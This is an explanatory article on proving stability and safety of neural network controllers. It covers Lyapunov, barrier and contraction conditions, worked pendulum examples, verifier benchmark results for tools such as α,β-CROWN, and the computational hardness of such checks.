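# Formal verification of neural network controllers: what verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can prove, and where they stop scaling

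## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller?

A neural network controller is a neural network that operates a machine. Many times a second, it takes in numbers describing the machine's condition, such as a drone's tilt and speed, and computes the next command for the motors. Formally verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the machine will behave as required from every starting condition in a stated range. Even successful trials cannot establish this, because they cover only the conditions tested.

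Neural controllers are spreading through fields such as autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation (Li, Zhong and colleagues, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). A small network flew the drone that won the 2025 Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition and beat three human world champions, sending commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. *LeLaR* (2025) reports the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based controller for pointing a satellite. The controller was trained entirely in simulation. These results show that neural controllers can perform well. Lujie Yang, a doctoral student at MIT, said in MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) that the neural controllers of humanoid robots and robotic dogs perform impressively but lack the guarantees that safety-critical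 systems need.

### A pendulum and its controller

The inverted pendulum is the usual small example. A ball sits at the end of a light rod, the rod turns on a hinge at its lower end, and a motor at the hinge applies a torque T to bring the rod upright. Two numbers describe the system at any moment: the angle θ between the rod and the upward vertical, and the angular velocity ω. This list of numbers is the state, and its length, here two, is the state dimension. The dynamics are the equations that give the state's rate of change:

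θ̇ = ω

ω̇ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cω)/(mL²)

Here m is the mass of the ball, L the length of the rod, c the friction and g the strength of gravity. The sine term is gravity pulling the rod further over, and the other term is the motor's torque minus friction. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification tools on twelve shared problems, includes this pendulum with m and L both 0.5, no friction, and gravity scaled to 1. The second equation then reduces to ω̇ = 2 sin θ + 8T. At a lean of 1 radian (57 degrees), a torque of about −0.21 would balance gravity.

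A controller is a rule that gives an action for each state, T = π(θ, ω). In this benchmark, π is a feedforward network, which is a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The dynamics and the controller together form the closed loop, in which the state determines the torque, the torque changes the state, and the new state determines the next torque. If time advances in steps, the dynamics are x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u is the action. Substituting the controller's output π(x(t)) for u(t) gives x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). Unless the model includes outside disturbances, the starting state therefore determines every later state and action.

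A specification is the exact statement to prove, including the set of states it covers. In the benchmark, the pendulum's rod starts with θ between 1.0 and 1.175 and ω between 0 and 0.2, so it leans 57 to 67 degrees from vertical and is either at rest or slowly falling. The specification requires θ to lie between 0 and 1 at every moment from 0.5 to 1 second. The controller therefore has half a second to bring the rod within 57 degrees of vertical, and for the next half second it must keep the rod from dropping below that angle or swinging past vertical. The starting set is a box, meaning each variable has a lower and an upper limit, and with two variables a box is a rectangle.

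### Why testing is not enough

Simulation cannot check every starting state in the rectangle, because each run checks only one and there are infinitely many. In each run, an engineer picks a starting state, runs the equations forward for one second, and looks at the angle.

Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose that the failing states fill one millionth of the box. A thousand random starts will all miss them with a probability of 99.9%, and even a million starts will all miss them 37% of the time. If n random runs all succeed, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failing fraction is below about 3/n. This bound applies to the distribution of states that the tester sampled, and a machine in use may meet a different one. For example, a gust of wind or another driver can push it into states that the tester rarely sampled.

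*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) showed, on simulated driving and a simulated walking humanoid, that reliably finding a single failure by random testing could take more compute than training the agent. The paper then used a failure predictor to choose the test cases, training it on weaker agents because they fail more often. This took 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one domain and 3,100 times fewer in the other. Directed search therefore finds faults much more efficiently, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

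In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a network with two layers of 16 neurons to brake, coast or accelerate behind another car on a highway. In testing, it never crashed in 1,000 simulated starts behind a hard-braking car. They then ran a verifier, which took 1.9 hours to find 11,059 regions of states in which the network's choice broke a rule they had proved safe. Simulating from one representative state in each region produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking car.

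A few of those crashes were spurious. In 181 cases in the first setting and 40 in the second, the car crashed even under emergency braking, which had been proved safe. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and finer steps removed the discrepancy, but the crash caused by the network remained in almost all of these cases. The two exercises also differed somewhat in coverage. The specification included traffic of two to five cars and every state from which a collision was still avoidable, and Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator draws its starting states from a small part of that range. If so, running it for longer would have helped little.

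A proof avoids the sampling problem because it uses the equations to cover whole sets of states at once. Its conclusion holds for every state in the box, including the corners.

### Three kinds of claim

The narrowest kind of claim concerns only the network, not the machine it controls. It consists of a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. For the pendulum, a claim might be that whenever the rod leans to the right, within certain limits, the network pushes left. Claims of this kind are the 
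staple of the yearly competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One of its long-standing problem sets uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs, from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. Proving such a property does not by itself show that the rod comes up, because the network may push in the right direction but too weakly.

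Claims about the closed loop over a finite time cover the machine as well as the network. Some require the system to avoid a set of states. For example, in one ARCH-COMP problem a car ahead suddenly slows down, and the following car must keep a safe distance for five seconds. Others require the system to reach a set of states, such as a wheeled robot that must arrive in a small target region within ten seconds. The pendulum specification also has this form, and it covers only one second, so a rod that toppled at 1.1 seconds would not violate it. Extending the time limit is difficult. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, points out that tools which compute the set of states a system can reach must approximate that set at every step, and the errors compound, so these tools cannot provide a guarantee for unlimited time.

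Claims about a system's behavior for all time take two forms, convergence and safety. Convergence means that the system tends to an equilibrium x\*, such as the rod standing still and upright, as time goes to infinity. The set of starting states from which this happens is called the region of attraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train controllers to make this region as large as possible, then try to prove that a given set lies inside it. Safety means that the system never leaves a safe set. Neither property implies the other. A pendulum can settle upright after swinging through a forbidden angle, and a car can avoid every collision without ever reaching its destination.

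No computer can follow a trajectory forever, so a proof for all time usually relies on a Lyapunov function for convergence or a barrier function for safety. Prebet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple car at a position p > 0 that must never reach zero. Its controller sets a new velocity v at least every T seconds. If every choice satisfies p + Tv > 0, the car is still on the positive side when the next choice comes, and the same reasoning applies again. To guarantee safety for all time, we then only need to check the network, by proving that for every p > 0 it outputs a v that satisfies this rule. The highway study takes the same approach with a more complicated rule, and a successful proof would have covered trips of any length.

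### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a specification and returns one of three answers. "Verified" means it found a proof covering every state in the specification. "Falsified" means it found a counterexample, a particular state for which the statement fails. "Unknown" means it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if every property it verifies is true, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness assumes no time limit, but in practice users set one. The procedure described in Li and colleagues' α,β-CROWN tutorial starts with a fast incomplete check and runs a complete search if that check is inconclusive. If the search runs out of time, the answer is still "unknown".

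The scoring rules of VNN-COMP suggest how much the field values soundness. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A counterexample is relatively easy to check by running the network on that input. A proof covers infinitely many inputs and can't be checked that way, so its user has to trust the program that produced it. The entrant SobolBox does not warrant that trust when it reports that a property holds. It works by sampling the network and optimising from the samples, and Ladner and colleagues report that its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

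A result of "unknown" does not mean that a controller is unsafe, as the ARCH-COMP results show. On a double pendulum with two links and four state variables, the tool CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, verified the same controller in 67 seconds after cutting the starting set into 225 pieces, and a third tool, JuliaReach, verified it in about 14 minutes. On a drone with twelve state variables, JuliaReach returned "unknown", while CORA proved the controller safe in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes. Both controllers therefore met their specifications, even though one tool in each case could not prove it. For a spacecraft-docking problem, CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown" on the full starting set. Simulations show no problem, but whether the specification holds is still an open question.

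In proofs of convergence, "falsified" typically means that a condition on the Lyapunov function was violated, which shows only that this particular function does not prove the claim. In their 2025 work, Li and colleagues simulated more than a million trajectories of another twelve-variable drone. Every one converged, yet longer searches kept finding states that violated the condition. The drone may well be stable from all the states they hoped to cover, and they have strong evidence that it is, but they have not proved it. For a two-variable pendulum, α,β-CROWN completed the proof in under four seconds.

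### What a guarantee is relative to

Verification of a neural network controller is always relative to a model of the dynamics, a set of starting states and a specification, so changing any of them can change the result.

The single pendulum shows how a small difference in the model can reverse the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified it, in between 0.6 and 4.1 seconds, while a fourth tool, immrax, falsified it. Neither result was a mistake. The network, the physics and the starting box were the same, but the timing of the controller differed. In the standard version, the network updates the torque every 0.05 seconds and the motor holds it constant in between, but immrax supports only controllers that adjust the torque continuously. With continuous control, a rod starting from the upper corner of the box does not get below 1 radian within the half second.

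The model can also include people. In an aircraft problem from the same report, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses among several permitted accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that it stays clear of the other aircraft for ten seconds if the pilot always takes the middle option. Both found a violation if the pilot always takes the worst option. The proof does not show that a real machine or pilot matches the model, and rounding errors in the computer are a separate concern.

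The set of starting states deserves the same attention, particularly where a results table shows only a tick. JuliaReach failed on the twelve-variable drone when six of the variables could start anywhere within ±0.4 and the other six started at zero, but succeeded when the range was ±0.004. The smaller set is a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, so it has a trillionth of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues list a cart balancing a pole as verified by CORA, with an asterisk because the proof covers a box with sides 40% as long as the benchmark specifies. The box is four-dimensional, so it covers under 3% of the specified volume.

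Finally, the specification determines what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a failure as any violation of the specification, and verifiers use the same definition. If the pendulum's motor overheats while the controller keeps the rod within its limits, the controller has still met its specification, because the specification includes no temperature limit.

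## How does a claim of stability or safety become an inequality that can be checked?

Lyapunov's method (1892) proves convergence by showing that an energy-like function V of the state falls at every step. This reduces a claim about all future time to a claim about a single step, that V is lower after the step than before it. That claim is an inequality in the current state, which a verifier can check over a whole set of states.

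### Why a falling function proves convergence

Write x⁺ for the state one step after x, so x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). Let S be a set of states that contains the equilibrium x\*. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues give the conditions under which S lies inside the region of attraction:

- Positivity: V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- Decrease: V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
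- Invariance: if x is in S, then x⁺ is in S too.

A trajectory that starts at x₀ in S never leaves S, so the decrease condition applies at every step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀), which tends to zero. Suppose V is continuous and S lies in a box. For any small distance r, V then has a positive minimum over the states in the box that are at least r away from x\*. Once V drops below that minimum, the state must be within r of x\*. Since this holds for every r, the state converges to x\*. κ gives a guaranteed rate of decrease for V. With κ = 0.19, for example, V falls by a factor of at least 100 within 22 steps.

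Positivity usually needs no checking, because designers build it into the formula for V. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses either a quadratic function centred on x\* or a neural network. The network version adds the absolute difference between the network's outputs at x and x\* to a term that grows with the distance from x\*. Both versions are zero at x\* and positive elsewhere, whatever weights training produces.

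### Fitting the condition to a box

Invariance is harder to establish because α,β-CROWN checks statements over boxes, and a box is rarely invariant. A pendulum near the edge of its box and swinging outward soon leaves the box and enters states that the proof does not cover. Sublevel sets, the states with V(x) < ρ for some number ρ, are the natural invariant sets because V cannot increase along a trajectory. But their shape depends on V, which may itself be a neural network, and the verifier does not accept such a set as input.

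Earlier work on neural controllers first proved the decrease condition over the whole box, then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues point out that this proof fails if V rises anywhere in the box, even in a corner that the final set would have excluded. They also note that the final set is smaller than it needs to be, because it must stop where it first touches the edge of the box.

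They illustrate the second drawback with a system of two variables that both shrink by 10% per step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and the box [−1, 1]². Every state in the box converges without leaving it, but the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside is a disc covering only 79% of the box. The loss grows quickly with the state dimension, since a ball fills 8% of the box around it in six dimensions and 0.03% in twelve.

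Their solution is to let S be the states in the box with V(x) < ρ, and to check the following for every x in the box:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in the box.

This condition is enough to prove both decrease and invariance. For any x in S, V(x) < ρ, so the first option is false and the second must hold. The next state x⁺ is therefore in the box, and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so x⁺ is also in S. States with V(x) ≥ ρ satisfy the condition automatically, so they no longer block the proof if V fails to decrease there or the next state leaves the box.

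The requirement that x⁺ stay in the box is needed because, in discrete time, a state can jump out of the box in one step, and a neural V may be low outside it, where the decrease condition has not been proved.

This logical statement is equivalent to one inequality. An "and" holds when the smallest of several quantities is at least zero, and an "or" holds when the largest is. If variable i has limits lᵢ and uᵢ, the statement becomes

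max{ V(x) − ρ, min[ (1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺), uᵢ − xᵢ⁺, xᵢ⁺ − lᵢ for every i ] } ≥ 0 for every x in the box.

This expression contains the dynamics, the controller and the Lyapunov function, but its only input is x. The user still has to choose ρ. Yang and colleagues use bisection to find the largest value that works, running the verifier again for each trial value.

### A worked example

Consider a system with one state variable that grows by 20% per step if left alone, and a controller that can push it back by at most 0.5:

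x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x), where sat(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

The controller is a ReLU network with two neurons. Its output equals x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, stays at −0.5 below that range, and stays at 0.5 above it. So x⁺ = 0.2x when |x| ≤ 0.5, x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5 when x > 0.5, and x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5 when x < −0.5.

The true region of attraction is easy to find by hand. At x = 2.5 the growth exactly cancels the strongest push, so the state does not change. Any state with |x| < 2.5 converges to zero. A state beyond 2.5 moves farther away. For example, a state that starts at 2.6 moves to 2.62, then 2.644, and so on.

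With V = x², the box [−3, 3] and κ = 0.19, the decrease condition does not hold everywhere in the box, because x = 3 leads to 3.1 and V rises from 9 to 9.61. The two-step method therefore proves nothing with this box.

The new condition does better. Since 1 − κ = 0.81 = 0.9², the decrease condition becomes |x⁺| ≤ 0.9|x|. This holds when |x| ≤ 0.5. For larger positive x, it requires 1.2x − 0.5 ≤ 0.9x, which means x ≤ 5/3, or about 1.67. The largest possible ρ is therefore (5/3)², about 2.78. From any state with |x| ≤ 5/3, the next state satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 1.5, so it stays in the box.

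| x | x⁺ | V(x) | 0.81 V(x) | V(x⁺) | Why x passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.006 | V falls enough |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.49 | V falls enough |
| 1.6 | 1.42 | 2.56 | 2.07 | 2.02 | V falls just enough |
| 2.0 | 1.90 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 3.61 | V(x) ≥ ρ |
| 3.0 | 3.10 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 9.61 | V(x) ≥ ρ |

The certified set covers two thirds of the true region of attraction. The state x = 2 does converge, but V falls by only 10% on the first step and the condition requires 19%. With κ = 0.01, the same calculation certifies every state up to about 2.44. A smaller κ certifies more states, but the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower.

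The example also shows a difficulty at the equilibrium, where the margin in the decrease condition shrinks to zero. For |x| ≤ 0.5, the margin is 0.81x² − 0.04x² = 0.77x². It is zero at the equilibrium for any choice of κ or ρ, because V(x) and V(x⁺) are both zero there.

### Continuous time

When time is continuous, the decrease condition concerns the rate of change of V along a trajectory. By the chain rule this is V̇ = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)), where f now gives the state's rate of change and the gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each variable. For the pendulum in the previous section,

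V̇ = (∂V/∂θ) ω + (∂V/∂ω)(2 sin θ + 8T),

and the condition is V̇ ≤ −κV. The gradient multiplies the dynamics in this expression, and products of this kind are hard to bound tightly.

The condition also requires a differentiable V, which makes positivity harder to build in. In their 2025 work on stabilizing controllers, Li and colleagues use a smooth network whose value at the equilibrium is close to zero but not exactly zero. This makes small violations near the equilibrium unavoidable, so they exclude a small region around it by choosing two levels c₁ < c₂ and checking the decrease condition only where V lies between them. A successful proof shows that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ reaches the region V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. If V̇ ≤ −κV between the two levels, reaching that region takes at most time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ.

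This is weaker than convergence because the proof does not cover what happens inside the inner region. The difference is small in the examples that Li and colleagues list, where the inner region takes up less than 0.1% of the volume of the region of attraction.

The box also needs different treatment, because a continuous trajectory cannot jump out of it and can leave only by crossing a face. The verifier therefore checks that the dynamics do not point outward on any part of a face where V ≤ c₂. This means that the rate of change of variable i must not be positive where the variable is at its upper limit, or negative where it is at its lower limit. A trajectory that starts in the part of the box where V ≤ c₂ then stays there, since it cannot cross a face and V is falling at the level c₂.

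Sometimes no controller can satisfy the condition on a face. If the pendulum is at the largest θ in its box and still swinging outward, θ̇ = ω is positive whatever torque the motor applies. The proof can succeed only if V is above c₂ at all such states, so the face condition constrains the Lyapunov function as well as the controller.

### Barrier functions for safety

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. To prove that the system never leaves the safe set, which must lie inside the box, the verifier checks that

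ḣ = ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. It never drops below h(x₀)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. The verifier can again treat this as an "or" over the box: either h(x) < 0 or the inequality holds.

The rule for the simple car in the previous section, p + Tv > 0 for position p and velocity v, can be rearranged as v > −p/T. This is the barrier condition with h = p and α = 1/T, except that the inequality is strict.

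An engineer may also want to know whether a safe action exists at every state, before choosing a controller. A function h for which one always does is a control barrier function. Checking this directly would mean searching over every allowed action at every state. There is a shortcut if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u, and the allowed actions form a polytope, such as a box. Then ḣ is linear in u, and its maximum is always at a corner of the polytope. The check becomes

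max over the corners u of [∇h(x) · (a(x) + B(x)u)] + αh(x) ≥ 0, or h(x) < 0.

A drone with four rotors, each with a minimum and a maximum thrust, has 16 corners.

For example, let p be a car's distance from a wall, v the rate at which p changes, and u an acceleration between −a and a. If h = p, then ḣ = v, which does not depend on u, so no choice of u can satisfy the condition when the car is close to the wall and approaching fast. A better choice is h = p − v²/(2a), which is positive when the distance exceeds the stopping distance. Then ḣ = v(1 − u/a), which is zero at the corner u = a and 2v at the corner u = −a. The larger of these values is never negative, so the condition holds at every safe state. An approaching car can keep h constant by braking fully, with u = a.

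This proves that a safe action is always available, but not that a particular neural network will choose it. Proving that requires the earlier check with π(x) in place of u. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies bounding methods related to those of α,β-CROWN to neural barrier functions and includes control inputs in the check.

### Claims that add variables

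So far the verifier has searched over the n state variables alone. Some claims need more.

| Claim | Variables to search over | For the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence or safety under a fixed controller | n | 2 |
| Existence of a safe action | n, with a maximum over corners | 2 |
| The same claims with d disturbance variables | n + d | 3, with one disturbance |
| Convergence with a state estimator | 2n | 4 |
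| Contraction, by comparing two states | 2n | 4 |

A disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, is an unknown input that can change at every step. The verifier has to cover every combination of x and w, so each component of w adds a variable. The tutorial's condition also allows V to rise a little: V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds a limit ν. If ν ≤ κρ, a state in the region V(x) < ρ cannot leave it, because V(x⁺) stays below (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

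The guarantee is then only that the state stays in the set, and it may no longer converge. In the worked example, suppose a disturbance shifts the state by up to 1/6 in either direction at each step. If |x| < 5/3, the next state has magnitude below 0.9 × 5/3 + 1/6 = 5/3, so the set remains invariant. But a constant disturbance of 1/6 makes the state settle at about 0.21 instead of zero.

A state estimator is necessary when sensors do not measure the whole state. For example, a pendulum's sensor might report only its angle, so the controller has to use an estimate of its velocity. The machine moves according to its true state x, while the controller responds to the estimate x̂, so the proof has to cover both. Yang and colleagues look for a Lyapunov function of both the state and the error e = x̂ − x, which doubles the number of variables. The pendulum goes from two variables to four, and a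 planar drone that senses its surroundings by lidar goes from four to eight.

### Contraction

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other. A contraction proof, unlike a Lyapunov proof, does not refer to a particular equilibrium, so it is useful for machines that must follow a changing path.

Whether a system is contracting depends on how we measure distance. In the worked example, the states 1.0 and 1.1 move to 0.70 and 0.82, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.12 even though both states move toward zero. Ordinary distance therefore does not show contraction. If we instead measure a small gap δ near x as (0.1 + x²)|δ|, which gives more weight to gaps far from zero, the same gap shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.07. A similar calculation works for every small gap in the certified set. With several variables, the weight is replaced by a matrix M(x), called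 the contraction metric, and the squared length of δ at x is δᵀM(x)δ.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, represent M with a neural network and verify it with α,β-CROWN. Their condition compares x with a neighbor y = x + δ and requires that

(y⁺ − x⁺)ᵀM(x⁺)(y⁺ − x⁺) ≤ λ²δᵀM(x)δ

for a fixed λ below 1. It must hold whenever both states lie in a set that an earlier Lyapunov proof has shown to be invariant. Checking nearby pairs is enough, because a path between two distant states consists of many short pieces and every piece shrinks. The search covers both x and δ, so a system with n variables becomes a problem with 2n.

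They tested four systems with two state variables each, so the verifier had to search over four variables per system. For comparison, they also tried a constant metric, which uses the same M at every state. The percentages below are shares of the region of attraction that they had already verified.

| System | Certified with neural metric | Certified with constant metric | Time for neural metric |
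|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 33.7% | 109 seconds |
| Polynomial system | 92.8% | 13.8% | 290 seconds |
| Two-machine power system | 100% | 31.3% | 62 seconds |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 88.6% | None | 5.8 hours |

Only the pendulum had a neural controller, and its check took over 70 times as long as the next slowest system's. Its controller and Lyapunov function came from Yang and colleagues, who had verified a region of attraction for a pendulum in 33 seconds. Comparing the two pendulum times doesn't isolate the effect of doubling the variables, because the contraction check also includes the metric network and extra products.

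Li and colleagues accepted the doubling to avoid an older condition based on derivatives of the closed loop, which do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU controller. The older condition also requires checking a matrix inequality, which usually involves 2ⁿ − 1 determinants.

For smooth networks in continuous time, contraction can still be practical to check with a matrix inequality that depends on x alone, so it does not always require twice the variables. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) splits the box into pieces and bounds every entry of the matrix on each piece to certify a pendulum with a neural controller. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certified the contraction condition for a drone with ten state variables after 644 seconds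 of training. It split the ranges of only two angles, into 100 pieces altogether, and checked 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices for each piece.

The drone result proves less than its dimension might suggest. Harapanahalli and colleagues neither proved that the region is invariant nor limited the control inputs, and some of their simulated trajectories left the region before the controller brought them back. Preciado (2026) points out in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* that even when two trajectories stay inside the verified region, the inequality guarantees that they approach each other only if some path joining their starting states also stays inside as the dynamics carry it forward.

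## Why is checking that inequality a hard global optimisation problem?

Each condition in the previous section requires some function F, built from the dynamics, the controller and the certificate, to satisfy F(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a box. Because F is continuous and the box includes its edges, F reaches a lowest value in the box, called its global minimum. The condition holds exactly when this minimum is at least zero, or positive if the specification requires F(x) > 0.

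A single state in the box with F(x) < 0 refutes the claim. To prove the claim, a verifier needs a non-negative lower bound on F that provably holds everywhere in the box. Evaluating F at individual states gives only upper bounds on F's minimum over the box.

### Why gradient descent cannot prove the claim

Gradient descent starts at some state and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers F fastest. It stops at a local minimum, where F is no higher than at any nearby state, but F may be lower elsewhere in the box.

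The one-variable system of the previous section shows the problem. The largest level ρ that works there is about 2.78. At ρ = 3 the claim is false, because F is negative when |x| is between 1.67 and 1.73, with its lowest value of −0.048 at about ±1.72. But F also has a local minimum at the equilibrium, where it is zero. Descent from any start with |x| below 0.95 converges to the equilibrium and misses the violation. About a third of random starts in the box are in this range.

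The claim is true for ρ = 2.7, and every run ends at a value of zero or more. With bad luck, every run on the false claim could also end at zero or more. A plot of F would settle the question if F had one variable, but we can't plot a function of six variables.

Convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl, avoid this problem because each local minimum is also a global minimum. The tangent plane at any point also lies below the whole function, so a single point yields a lower bound. F is generally non-convex because of the sine in the pendulum's dynamics, the products in V̇ and the mixture of positive and negative weights in the network.

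Sicun Gao of the University of California San Diego, commenting for MIT in 2024 on the work of Yang and colleagues, said that proofs based on neural Lyapunov functions involve "hard global optimization problems", which makes scalability the main bottleneck. He was assessing the methods of that time, but the mathematical results on how hard the problem is do not depend on the method.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

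The standard way to show that a problem is hard is to show that solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. For neural network verification, that known problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. For 3-SAT, the certificate is the satisfying choice. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

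Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too. Their problem asks whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, which amounts to searching for a counterexample. They turned a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

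where each q is either an input x or, for a "not", 1 − x. This y is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y values, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the formula is satisfiable.

However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude these intermediate values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the neurons fail to exclude them. For example, setting every input to one half passes the check. The three parts of each clause then add up to 1.5, so every y equals 1 and every formula appears satisfiable.

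Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and also found a simpler version with one hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − qⱼ₁ − qⱼ₂ − qⱼ₃)

on the box where every input is between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs make up each absolute value, so the network has 2n + m neurons. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is zero at such a point only when every clause is satisfied. N therefore reaches n/2 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise stays below it.

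Let F(x) = n/2 − N(x). F is positive everywhere on the box exactly when no assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, so a program that could always decide whether a global minimum is positive could also solve 3-SAT. At each corner of the box, F equals the number of violated clauses. A corner that violates one clause has F = 1, and no small step away from it lowers F, even if some other corner has F = 0. With 100 variables, the box has about 10³⁰ corners.

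To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, but they didn't prove that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active (they pass their input on) and which are inactive. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can finish the check in polynomial time. A brute-force verifier could try every list, but k ReLUs have 2ᵏ possible lists. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists.

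### Hardness from the dynamics

The result for ReLU networks covers a network with linear specifications. A control claim also involves the dynamics, which can make the problem hard on their own.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) argue that, for a Lyapunov function V computed by a ReLU network, checking positivity and checking the decrease condition are both co-NP-complete. Such a V is piecewise affine, meaning that the box divides into regions and V is a linear function plus a constant on each. Co-NP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short certificates. In verification, a counterexample is such a certificate.

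The hardness proof for the decrease condition needs only one region, where the gradient of V is constant and V̇ is therefore a weighted sum of the components of the dynamics. If the dynamics are quadratic, the verifier must decide whether a quadratic function is nonnegative anywhere on a polytope, a problem Murty and Kabadi had already shown to be NP-complete. The argument that the decrease problem belongs to co-NP has a gap because, like the original proof for ReLU networks, it uses a counterexample as the certificate without limiting its number of digits.

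Both of these checks concern a particular V, but deciding directly whether a system is stable is also hard. Yarbrough and colleagues cite an earlier result that this question is strongly NP-hard even for simple homogeneous systems without a neural network, such as those whose equations contain only cubic terms. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when the numbers in it are small.

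### What hardness does not imply

All these results concern worst cases. If P and NP differ, some networks and systems are hard to verify, but a trained controller need not resemble a network built from a logic formula. Katz and colleagues expected their verifier to perform poorly in the worst case, but it proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, so it checked far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases.

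NP-hardness also does not imply that the worst cases take exponential time. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method exists, but the time could grow like 2^√n, which is faster than any polynomial and much slower than 2ⁿ. Researchers have closed this gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

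The exponential time hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a disproof in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported in their blog *Computational Complexity* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days, with its own method and a computer-checked proof. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. NP-hardness therefore no longer supports the argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case.

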